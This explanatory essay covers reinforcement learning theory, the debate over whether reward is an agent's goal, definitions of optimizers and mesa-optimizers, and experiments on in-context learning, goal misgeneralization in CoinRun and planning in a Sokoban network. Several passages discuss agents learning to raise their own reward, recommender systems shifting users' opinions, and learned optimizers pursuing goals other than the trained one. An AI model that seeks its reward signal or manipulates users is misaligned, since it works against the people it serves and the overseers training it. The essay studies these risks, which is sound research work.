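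The effect of a reward of 10 depends on the rewards for the alternatives. In the expected update, it strengthens an action if the alternatives receive 5 and weakens it if they receive 11. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, applies this by having the model write several answers to the same prompt and comparing each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers count as +0.75 and the others as −0.25. (The method usually also rescales these numbers.) If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, the scores produce no update because each one equals the average.

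In the same setting, a score changes the policy less, on average, than a correction does. If a teacher told the learner that left was the correct lever, the usual update for the left logit would be α(1 − *p*), whichever lever the policy had pulled. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected update is only *p* times as large. When *p* is 0.01, the update from the correction is therefore a hundred times the expected update from the reward.

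### What the policy never tries

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also explains why exploration matters. A policy that pulls the left lever one time in a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of never pulling it in a hundred tries. If it never does, the left lever's reward has no effect on the policy during those tries. The left lever can still become more likely if the right one scores below the baseline, since the two probabilities add up to one, but that change doesn't depend on the reward the left lever would have given.

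Too little exploration can make a mistake permanent. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the right lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. A program tries each once and from then on pulls whichever has the higher average. There is a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent chance that left gives nothing on its only try and right gives a reward. Left's average then stays at 0, right's average can never fall that low, and the program pulls the worse lever for ever. An occasional random pull would eventually correct this, but random pulls of the worse lever would lose some reward.

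Some methods are guaranteed to find the best policy. Value iteration, for example, stores a value for every state and repeatedly updates each value from those of its neighbours. Suppose a corridor has four squares, with a reward of 1 for entering the last one and a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. The first pass gives the third square a value of 1, the second pass gives the second square 0.9, and the third pass gives the first square 0.81. An agent on the first square can then use these values to walk towards the reward, even though it has never received it.

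In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner imagines the same procedure applied to a drug that would be extremely rewarding but is on the other side of the world. After enough passes, the agent sets off to get it. Turner argues that this guarantee doesn't carry over to real agents. A machine that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so no sensible training procedure explores that thoroughly.

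He is right that the guarantee fails, but that doesn't show that the agent will miss the reward. A planner with an accurate model of the world can discover the drug's value without trying it. A large network can also generalize from actions it has tried to ones it hasn't. Oliver Sourbut noted this in the discussion under the essay, as an exception to his point that an untried action can't be reinforced.

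In that discussion, Wei Dai considered a case that combines two of the entry points, in which an agent receives its reward as an input and training also uses the reward to adjust the agent's parameters. A curious agent might notice that the reward depends on its behaviour and consider trying to raise it, and training would then favour a version of the agent that did try. Quintin Pope replied that if the agent never explores in that direction, the update has nothing to strengthen. Another commenter thought this was little protection, because a single attempt might be enough to start the process.

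Training can convey only the part of a reward function that the agent encounters, which is much smaller than the whole function. Two reward functions might both give 1 for putting rubbish in a bin, while one also gives 1,000 for setting fire to the building. If the agent never starts a fire during training, the two functions produce the same numbers, the same updates and the same final policy, so the difference between them can't affect how that policy treats fire.

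### Which goals a reward function can express

Designers write reward functions to express what they want, and the reward hypothesis holds that an expected sum of rewards can capture any goal.

Whether this is true depends partly on what the function can take into account. In the usual setting, the reward depends only on the current state and the action taken there, and such a function is called Markov. David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some simple tasks have no Markov reward function that captures them. Here is a small task of this type. A robot goes back and forth between two rooms and turns left or right in each. The designer wants it to turn the same way in both rooms and doesn't care which way. Let the rewards be *a* for left and *b* for right in the first room, and *c* for left and *d* for right in the second:

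| Turns | Total reward | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| left, left | *a* + *c* | yes |
| right, right | *b* + *d* | yes |
| left, right | *a* + *d* | no |
| right, left | *b* + *c* | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore can't pick rewards that make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales the rewards in one of the rooms.

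The designer can solve this problem by including the robot's last turn in the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the next turn matches it. The result therefore mainly limits what a reward function can do with a fixed description of the world, rather than which goals it can express at all. This still matters in practice, because someone has to notice that the description leaves out necessary information. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function for a small environment or shows that none exists.

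Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. Four of these conditions are the standard ones for maximizing expected utility. One of the four, independence, requires that if you prefer B to A, you still prefer B when a coin toss might replace either with the same third option.

A reasonable-sounding safety rule violates this condition. Suppose a driver wants to go as fast as possible while keeping the overall chance of a crash at or below 1 per cent. Route A has a crash risk of 0.5 per cent, and route B is faster with a risk of 0.9 per cent, so the driver prefers B. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the driver must take a third road, with a risk of 1.2 per cent, or may take the chosen route. The overall risk is 0.85 per cent with A and 1.05 per cent with B, so the driver now prefers A. A preference based on an expected sum of rewards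 can't switch like this, because the third road adds the same amount to both totals.

Their remaining condition is that putting the same first step before two possible futures may shrink or stretch the difference in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step. A diner who wants every meal to differ from the last one violates this condition, since fish today makes meat better tomorrow and meat today makes fish better. As with the two rooms, adding a memory of the last meal to the state would fix the problem. The driver's rule is harder to repair because it depends on probabilities across all possible journeys, which no single journey contains.

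Even when a suitable reward function exists, it isn't unique. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to add rewards without changing which policies are best, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, and adds to each step

γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1 and a robot starts three squares from the exit of a maze. If the potential is minus the distance to the exit, each step closer earns an extra 1 and each step away loses 1. Every route to the exit then earns exactly 3 extra, however much the robot wanders, because all the steps in between cancel. If the designer had rewarded steps towards the exit and forgotten to penalize steps away from it, the robot could have collected reward for ever by pacing back and forth.

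The extra rewards can make learning much faster, since the robot gets useful feedback long before it first reaches the exit. But the designer doesn't necessarily value each step. Two reward functions can have the same best policies and still be very different training signals, so we can't infer what the designer wanted from the reward values alone.

### Whether reward is the agent's goal

In his essay, Turner argues more broadly that reward changes the agent, or "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and should not be understood as a measure of how good an outcome is, which is what a utility function provides. He suggests replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater".

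His example is someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Those might include "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends" and the habit of taking out a wallet at a cash register. They might also include "this pizza will be so rewarding", but a thought about reward gets stronger only if the person had it, or something close to it.

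Turner applies the same reasoning to a machine whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever made the machine recognize and pick up rubbish. Even if it later works out that the button changes how it will behave, it won't necessarily want the button pressed, just as training in a blue room wouldn't necessarily make it want blue walls. He also predicts that trained agents won't care mainly about reward. Experiments would have to test that prediction, but the point about meaning doesn't depend on the result.

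Textbooks seem to say the opposite. Turner quotes the standard introduction to the field, which defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". He doesn't think this is just loose wording, and he admits he believed it himself during his doctorate. The same language is still common. Lambert writes of training on human preferences that "the reward model is the optimization target".

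In the discussion, Daniel Filan defended the textbooks, arguing that the agent's job is to find a policy that maximizes reward, in the sense that researchers would replace a training algorithm that didn't. Another commenter quoted the blogger nostalgebraist, who calls reinforcement learning a way of stating a problem, not a technique for solving one. On this view, "maximize expected reward" states the problem, as "minimize (*x* − 7)²" does, without describing what happens inside the solution.

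A third reading, which two commenters reached separately, removes most of the conflict. Training aims at reward in the sense that it changes the parameters in whatever direction is expected to raise reward, but the trained policy may or may not aim at it. In the two-lever example, the trained policy consists of two logits, perhaps 3 and −3, and nearly always pulls the left lever. The rewards of 11 and 10 helped produce those logits but don't appear in them, and the policy cannot represent a reward. It is therefore misleading to say that the logits maximize reward, though the phrase fairly describes the procedure that set them.

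Evan Hubinger replied to Turner that alignment researchers already knew this. He said that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper he co-wrote, was very explicit that nobody knows how to produce an agent that really optimizes a given reward function. His co-author Chris van Merwijk asked whether any disagreement remained. One person might call the reward function an objective that affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations, and another might agree about everything except calling it an objective. Van Merwijk thought that these two people understood the mechanism in the same way and disagreed only about whether to use the word "objective".

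The record mostly supports Hubinger on who made the point first. Another commenter found it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where Eric Drexler wrote that rewards serve "not as sources of value to agents, but as signals that guide training". Turner replied that people who say they know the point still reason as if they didn't, and mentioned a senior researcher who had made the mistake in a private exchange and acknowledged it. He also objected that Hubinger's 2019 paper calls the reward function a "base objective", which invites the confusion. That complaint about vocabulary is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the idea was new.

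The lever example gives some support to the stronger part of his claim, that reward is a different kind of thing from utility. Utilities of 11 and 10 express the same preferences as utilities of 1 and 0, but when these numbers are used as rewards without a baseline, 11 and 10 can lower the probability of the better lever from 0.5 to 0.02 in one pull, which 1 and 0 can't do. The effect of a reward depends on when it arrives, what else the policy has tried and how the algorithm processes it, none of which is relevant to a utility function. Turner names shaping as the most prominent exception to the habit of treating reward as a statement of what the designer values.

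But the essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. In November 2022, Turner withdrew the statement that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it, because it isn't always true, even of methods like REINFORCE. In September 2023, he added a note limiting the essay to such methods, in which the policy learns directly from reward without planning through a model of the world. He also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as choosing whatever maximizes its expected future reward, does pursue reward. Hubinger made the related point that designers often build reward functions as objectives, and that anyone who had AIXI could use a reward function to build a reward maximizer directly.

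The role of a reward function depends on where an algorithm uses the reward. A planner that compares imagined futures by their predicted reward uses the function much like a utility function, whereas a parameter update uses it only to change how the policy will act in the future.

The dispute matters less in practice than its heat suggests. Turner concluded that researchers should stop looking for reward functions that would be safe to maximize and work instead on which habits of thought training builds. Richard Ngo, another commenter, objected that improving the reward function is one of the few ways to influence those habits. If trainers reward an agent for lying, he argued, they will tend to get a less honest agent, whether or not honesty or reward is its goal. Turner accepted this common-sense version of the claim and doubted only that anyone could yet tell which subtler changes to a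 reward function would lead to better thinking.

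## Whether the optimizer is the system or the process that designed it

Daniel Filan, who works on AI safety, worried that engineers could deploy an optimizer without knowing it. A team might use reinforcement learning, which they know is an optimization process, to select a network that controls some machine. The finished network might also be an optimizer, choosing its actions by its own standard, which has so far agreed with the reward. Filan wanted a definition that would let people identify this second optimizer from the network's code before running it.

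### The bottle cap and the liver

Under one simple definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Filan offered two counterexamples, the first of which came largely from Demski.

Without a cap, the water in a bottle would evaporate or spill when someone knocked the bottle over, so the simple definition makes the cap an optimizer of the amount of water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay inside. He didn't find this example very compelling, because Yudkowsky's test already excludes the cap. Under that test, the cap isn't an optimizer because "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more simply than any goal does.

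The liver is a harder case because it is so complicated. It seems wrong to say that a liver is optimizing its owner's bank balance, but the simple definition implies that it is. The owner needs a working liver to stay alive and earn money, and given how the rest of the body works, it is hard to think of anything else a liver could do that would make its owner much richer.

The feedback definition handles both cases. The cap contains no loop, because the amount of water in the bottle doesn't affect what the cap does, and a leaking cap keeps leaking. The loop was in the design process, where someone noticed a leak and changed the next cap. The liver does contain loops, but they respond to signals in the blood, not to its owner's salary. When blood sugar rises after a meal, the liver stores some of the sugar, and when blood sugar falls, it releases some.

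A reader suggested that the cap and the liver are at least "downstream" from an optimizer. Filan replied that this wording would also put the earth's crust downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since hotels need ground to stand on. The feedback definition suggests a stricter rule, that a thing is the product of optimization for some quantity only if that quantity was part of the signal that selected it. The cap meets this condition for preventing leaks, because leaks affected which caps got through the design process. The crust does not meet it for the number of hotels, nor the liver for bank balances, because those quantities had no effect on how the crust formed or how livers evolved.

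Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms that tries to stay on its bottle. This cap has a feedback loop, because it responds to attempts to remove it. *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* treats such differences as a matter of degree, much as Flint does with the ball and the robot. That seems reasonable, but it makes the ordinary cap an optimizer to a small degree, while under the feedback definition it isn't one at all.

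### A definition that requires search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the bottle cap to introduce a narrower definition. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well by an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, so good results alone don't satisfy it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its designers or its training optimized it for, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every trained AI system has a purpose. The purpose of a network that labels pictures is to make few errors, but the network doesn't usually search for anything while labeling.

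"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimizer. If training produces a network that searches, the network is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer ("mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"). The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The network's objective is whatever happened to produce good performance in training, not something a programmer wrote. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, a network trained to reach doors might search for routes to red things.

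This definition excludes many systems that the feedback definition includes. The snow-covered planet, the leaking tank, the cooling coffee and a thermostat all have feedback, but none compares alternatives. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* uses the thermostat as its central example of something that isn't search. There, "search" means what Demski calls selection, and a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers.

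A guided missile comes closer to qualifying. It may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course with an explicit formula. Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* that such a missile would still lack a "goal" in the sense used for learned optimizers, because it never generates a set of options to choose from. This definition is far from ordinary usage, in which the missile's goal is to hit its target.

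Taken literally, the definition excludes natural selection, since nothing in nature contains an explicit statement of fitness. It may exclude humans too, because probably no part of the brain stores a single objective for a person to maximize. Yet Hubinger and colleagues use evolution and humans as their main illustration of a base optimizer and a learned one. They say they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, and an illustration can be useful without fitting the definition exactly. But the mismatch suggests that "explicitly represented" is too strict.

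Hubinger explained to Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) why the definition is narrow. He and his co-authors wanted to ask how likely a training process is to produce an optimizer. That's difficult to answer without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside, so a definition based on behaviour wouldn't help. He also expected training to produce search in particular, because search is a fairly simple procedure that generalizes well.

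The 2019 paper has a small model of when training would favour search. It measures optimization in bits, as Yudkowsky does. Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and the task has *N* kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Training has to divide its bits among all *N*, but a network that searches as it runs can devote the whole search to the situation it is in. Suppose also that building this search takes 100 of the 1,000 bits, and that the search then supplies 10 bits each time. The total applied to each situation is:

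| Kinds of situation (*N*) | Without search: 1,000/*N* | With search: 900/*N* + 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 500 | 460 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 19 |

Search is a waste of effort with two situations, breaks even with ten, and nearly doubles the total with a hundred. In the general version, training has *P* bits and building a search of *x* bits costs *f*(*x*), so the best choice is the *x* that maximizes

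(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes, for example, that the cost of building a search doesn't depend on the number of situations. It also describes which design would work best, not whether training could find it. Gradient descent makes small changes, so it may not find a search algorithm if a partly built one performs no better than none.

Training may therefore produce something in between. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares current networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move, too little time to examine many continuations, and so relies on rules of thumb. The grandmaster developed those rules over years of play, often with time for a proper search, but applying them isn't a search.

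Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to make learned search more likely, because a network that can store intermediate results can compute for longer. Memory also matters for the feedback definition, since it can give a trained network its own feedback loop, whether or not the network searches.

### Two networks and two arms

The writer Gwern illustrates this with an example similar to the earlier choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. The first network has no memory and receives no input. REINFORCE trains it until it nearly always chooses left, and then the training stops. If someone then swaps the rewards, the network keeps choosing left and gets nothing, because the rewards can no longer affect it.

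Restarting the training would fix this, but slowly. If the network chooses left with probability 0.99, the expected update is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 times the learning rate, about 1/25 of its size at even odds.

The second network is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next, and its input is the history of its rewards. The same algorithm trains it, and training again stops before the swap. This network chooses the wrong arm perhaps five times and then changes to the other, although its parameters stay fixed.

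For this to work, the rewards also have to swap occasionally during training. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* includes that condition in a version where the network goes left or right in a T-shaped maze and the reward sometimes changes sides. If the reward were always in the left arm during training, a recurrent network could get a perfect score by ignoring its history.

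Waiting for five failures before switching arms can be the best policy if the good arm sometimes fails. Suppose the good arm pays half the time and the bad arm never pays. The network has been choosing left, and there is a 4 per cent chance that the payoffs have just swapped, or odds of 1 to 24. Left always fails if they have swapped and fails half the time if they haven't, so each failure doubles the odds of a swap. After four failures the odds are 16 to 24. After five they are 32 to 24, and a swap is more likely than not. Gwern considers the trained network equivalent to a Bayesian reasoner that tracks this probability and switches arms at the right moment.

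Gwern was criticizing Turner's claim about reward, which by then covered only methods that do no planning, such as REINFORCE. He argues that even this narrower claim fails, because an algorithm that does no planning can produce a policy that does. Evolution can't plan, but it produced people who plan how to win at Go. Conversely, engineers often use a planner that needs a lot of computation to train a network that needs much less and acts without planning. So knowing that a training algorithm doesn't plan for reward isn't enough to determine whether the policies it produces do.

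This seems right as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't show how often training produces such policies, and the example doesn't even show that this network plans. Gwern notes that in the maze version, the network might learn only to count recent failures and change direction after a certain number. Such a counter doesn't model the arms or compare options. Hubinger's definition would exclude it but might include a network that calculated the odds and compared the two arms, even if the two networks made the same choices.

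The feedback definition includes both the counter and the calculator. The alternatives are the two arms, the signal is the recorded reward, and the outcome of each choice affects later choices. Changing only the signal should change the result. If someone altered the record so that payments appeared as 0 and failures as 1, the counter would settle on the arm that never pays.

### Whether a designer's adaptation counts

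Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test usually excludes a finished policy but includes the same policy taken together with its training process. Gwern's memoryless network fits this pattern exactly, but the recurrent one is harder to classify. Its choices adapt to the swap, but its rule for turning reward histories into choices never changes, and the formal part of the paper defines a policy as a rule that turns the available information into actions. Whether the recurrent network passes the test depends on whether "policy" means that rule or the arm the network currently prefers.

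When Kenton and colleagues presented the work online, Ryan Carey made a similar objection. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. Everitt suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant probably wouldn't.

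Another reader, Roman Leventov, objected that most people think of agents as physical systems. A thermostat combined with the history of its design is an object only in an unusual sense.

That objection matters most for prediction. Including the designers helps explain why a thermostat suits its purpose, but it doesn't help predict what will happen tonight in the room with the cooling unit, because the designers never learned of the change. The feedback definition avoids this problem because it includes only loops that have run. If the manufacturer monitors its thermostats and sends them new software, though, the design loop is still running, and the thermostat and manufacturer together can correct the mistake.

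Kenton and colleagues have a good reason to look at how a system came about. Some researchers worry that a program trained to recommend content will nudge users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy is to reward the program for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The prediction uses a model of the user's original opinions, so changing those opinions should not increase the program's reward.

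But engineers commonly build such a prediction from records of past users, whose opinions did shift in response to what they saw. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would differ, and so would the predictions and the trained program. The program's policy therefore depends on how its recommendations change people's minds. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the program may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way after all, which someone who studied only the finished program could easily miss.

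The number of agents in a system also depends on how finely the system is described. In a common training setup, one component (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor optimizes only for the critic's estimates and the critic optimizes only for the accuracy of those estimates. A coarser model contains a single agent that optimizes for reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate, so the question of which part of a system is the optimizer may have more than one correct answer.

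A system may have no part that is the optimizer. *Optimizer*, a short reference page, warns against assuming that all optimization is done by some particular thing. It proposes comparing two states of the world that differ in only one region. If only one state leads to optimization, that's good evidence for attributing the optimization to that region. In a heated room, replacing the thermostat's bending strip with a stiff one stops the temperature from returning to 20 degrees, so this test would attribute the optimization to the strip. But emptying the fuel tank has the same effect. The comparison identifies parts that the feedback loop needs, and there can be several.

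### Evolution and humans

Human beings are the usual example of an optimizer produced by another optimizer. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. Plants and most other organisms follow responses that evolution fixed in advance, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that humans also search for plans that serve their own objectives. Few people care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* describes a man who wants children because he likes them, but does not want to spread his genes by donating to hundreds of sperm banks.

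Natural selection continues, but it doesn't correct individuals. A couple's use of contraception affects which genes are common in later generations, but the couple never receives that result as a signal. Gwern's essay uses a programming term for this, saying that evolution plays no role at "runtime". Faster feedback loops do affect people during their lives, as they learn from experience and compare plans before acting.

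In these loops, a target state is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim for, and a success metric is a quantity that represents how good a state is. For example, someone who eats a good ice cream gets a reward signal in the brain and may later cross town for another one. Eating ice cream is the target state, and the reward signal conveys the success metric. Under the feedback definition, the metric supplies the signal for learning, and learning selects the target states.

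Babies are born with very few target states (suckling is one), and people learn most of the others. Evolution therefore gave humans a success metric different from its own, which they use to learn their goals, rather than a list of goals that turned out slightly wrong. Protected sex is one of these learned target states, and it scores well on the human metric but badly on evolution's.

This distinction may also settle part of the argument over Turner's essay. Reward can be a success metric for an agent that never has reward as a target state. The case for calling it a metric is strongest for agents that keep learning. A diner who chooses between a favourite restaurant and an unknown one has to weigh a meal that is probably good against information about a place that might be better. It's hard to explain that choice without some common quantity for comparing the two. The argument isn't conclusive,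 though, because an agent could also explore by occasionally trying something at random, without comparing the options.

Engineers sometimes deliberately build two levels of optimization. Gwern describes a 2018 project in which DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. The aim was to win, but the result of a game supplies at most one bit of information about everything the agents did in it. Each agent therefore learned within games from points for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could collect many points and still lose, so a second, slower process selected the point values by wins. After each set of matches, it replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, and the alterations included how much each event was worth.

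### Which loop is still running

It's often easier to say which feedback loops are still running, what each one selects, and which signal it uses than to say whether the optimizer is a system or the process that designed it.

| System | Loop still running | What it selects | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottle cap in use | None | – | – |
| Liver | Through the blood | Storing or releasing sugar | Blood sugar |
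| Memoryless network after training | None | – | – |
| Recurrent network after training | Through its record of rewards | Left or right arm | Recorded reward |
| AlphaZero during a match | Through its table of averages | Lines of play | Estimated result |
| Person, when learning | Through experience | Habits and target states | Reward signals in the brain |

The answers help predict how a system will respond when its circumstances change. If a loop is still running, the system should adjust in the direction the signal favours, even if the signal no longer matches what the designer wanted. If every loop has stopped, the old behaviour should continue whether or not it still works, as it did in the memoryless network.

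Several feedback loops can act on the same system at once. Suppose a company fixes a language model's parameters and releases the model as a chatbot. Training has stopped for that version, but a user's complaints can still change the chatbot's next answer. The company may also collect user ratings and train the next version on them. The feedback loop within the conversation selects answers based on what the user writes, while the company's much slower loop selects parameters based on ratings. A change in what users rate highly would affect the next version but not the current one.

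These questions are hardest to answer when the loop is inside a network. A large network could generate and compare several plans between receiving an input and producing an output, and an outside observer would see only the plan it chose. The recurrent network and the failure counter show that matching behaviour isn't enough to establish whether the system itself is optimizing. An experimenter would have to find the network's internal estimate of how good each plan is, alter that estimate, and see whether the choice changes with it.

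## Experiments that test trained networks for search and goals

Researchers have come close to running this experiment on a few small game-playing networks by altering the numbers inside a network that correspond to a plan. An easier test is to change the rewards or the surroundings and record what the network does, without looking inside it. This can show that a feedback loop is working, but not that the network searches internally.

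### Learning after training has stopped

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network like the one in Gwern's example. The network received each reward as an input, and the training algorithm also used the reward to adjust the network's parameters. After enough training, the network could learn within a task while its parameters stayed constant. Its way of learning could also differ from the training algorithm's, for example in how it explored or how quickly it changed its choices.

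Such a network might only be recalling solutions from its training. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, cite a 2023 experiment by Laskin and colleagues that makes this unlikely. Laskin's team trained networks on problems like choosing between levers, then tested them on new problems in which the best levers were the opposite of those in training. The networks' choices still improved with experience.

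Song and colleagues tried something similar with existing large language models. The model answers a question and gets a score. In the next round, the prompt contains the question and the model's earlier answers and scores, with each score labelled "Reward". The parameters never change, so any improvement has to come from the text in the prompt.

One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The model, GPT-4.1, worked in steps, and the same model with a different prompt scored each step from 0 to 3 by how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. The results for 100 problems, with 50 attempts at each except in the first row, were:

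| Method | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt | 6% |
| Reflexion (the model reflects on its attempts in words) | 44% |
| Self-Refine (the model criticizes and revises its answer) | 47% |
| Best-of-*n* | 49% |
| Rewards in the prompt, model decides when to explore | 84% |
| Rewards in the prompt, instructions alternate | 90% |

In the last row, the instructions alternated between asking for an answer unlike all the earlier ones and asking for the best answer given the highest-scoring earlier ones. Best-of-*n* had an advantage in this comparison because a program that recognized correct solutions chose its final answers.

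The low score for best-of-*n* suggests that fresh attempts at some problems almost always fail. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 6 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts would solve about 95 per cent of the problems. A model that can see its earlier failures might do better just by not repeating them, which wouldn't require any reward.

Song and colleagues tested this by asking the model for a different answer each time and leaving out the rewards, and it did significantly worse. Performance also fell when they set every reward to 0 and when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. These results are good evidence that the reward numbers act as a signal. A stricter test would be to reverse the rewards and check whether the answers get worse, as the failure counter's choices would.

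In another test, the model had to write the abstracts of research papers published after its training data ended. Its score, which measured overlap with the real abstract, kept rising over 200 rounds, while the scores for best-of-*n* and Reflexion soon levelled off. The model couldn't have memorized these abstracts, so it probably got information about them from the score. However, the score was a form of recall, which doesn't penalize extra words, so longer answers could account for some of the rise.

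Song and colleagues say their method beats Self-Refine and Reflexion in every setting, but their results include ties and a few losses. On one mathematics competition, the model Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 80 per cent of the problems with rewards and 83 per cent with Self-Refine, a difference of one problem in thirty. They also note that in earlier studies of lever problems, language models often needed artificial help and still couldn't compete with standard algorithms.

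The 2016 networks and the language models both satisfy the feedback definition while they are in use. The alternatives are actions or answers, the signal is the reward, and the loop runs through the network's memory or through the prompt. Neither result is evidence of internal search, since a model could imitate its high-scoring answers without comparing several candidates before it writes one. Song and colleagues examined attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, in Qwen3-32B. They found that 597 of 2,048 heads gave high-scoring and low-scoring answers different amounts of attention, when chance alone would produce about 100. This is only a correlation, which imitation could produce as easily as search.

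### The agent that runs past the coin

Another behavioural test separates two things that always went together in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

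They counted these runs separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck, because dying and getting stuck are failures of skill. The coin is often on the agent's way, so they also estimated how often an agent would collect it by accident, by checking how often their agent passed through an invisible coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The replication suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and getting stuck less often.

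The coin may still have some weak influence on the agent. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than the invisible-coin baseline would predict.

More varied training largely removes the problem. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that an agent trained with coins spread over just the rightmost 20 per cent of each level could find coins anywhere. This fits the earlier point that an agent learns only from the part of the reward function it encounters in training.

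The trained agent has a feedback loop through the screen, because it responds to obstacles as they appear. Moving only the coin changes the agent's course very little, so the coin is at most a small part of what drives this loop. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent searches for routes to the right-hand end or follows a rule such as "run right and jump over things". It may therefore have learned only a habit, although researchers often say that it learned the wrong goal.

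### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind introduced a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well. The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Its training was model-free, meaning that the researchers used reward to adjust its parameters and didn't supply a simulator of the game.

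The network behaves like a planner. For example, it solves more puzzles if it has extra time to compute before its first move, though a large collection of rules of thumb might benefit from extra time too. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs. They fitted simple formulas, called linear probes, to read specific facts from these activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from where.

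The probes did far better than control probes that saw only the board. The network had therefore computed something about its own future moves that such simple formulas couldn't get from the board. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths became more accurate if the agent had to stand still for five steps.

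They then tested whether the network used this information, with 400 specially designed levels that each had a short route and a long one. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box that it had to push. The agent normally took the short route. On its squares, Bush and colleagues added the pattern that the probe read as "never" to the activations, and on the long route they added the pattern for the direction of its first move. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns of about the same size from random probes:

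| Layer | Agent's route, real probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, real probe | Box's route, random probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns sometimes worked too, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the network. But the real patterns worked much better, especially in the third layer, which is strong evidence that the network acts on the plan it represents.

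Full planning also requires the network to evaluate its plans, and the evidence for this was weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network starts to form a direct route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. This looks like evaluation, but they describe the evidence as qualitative, and a process that extends paths wherever it can might produce the same examples.

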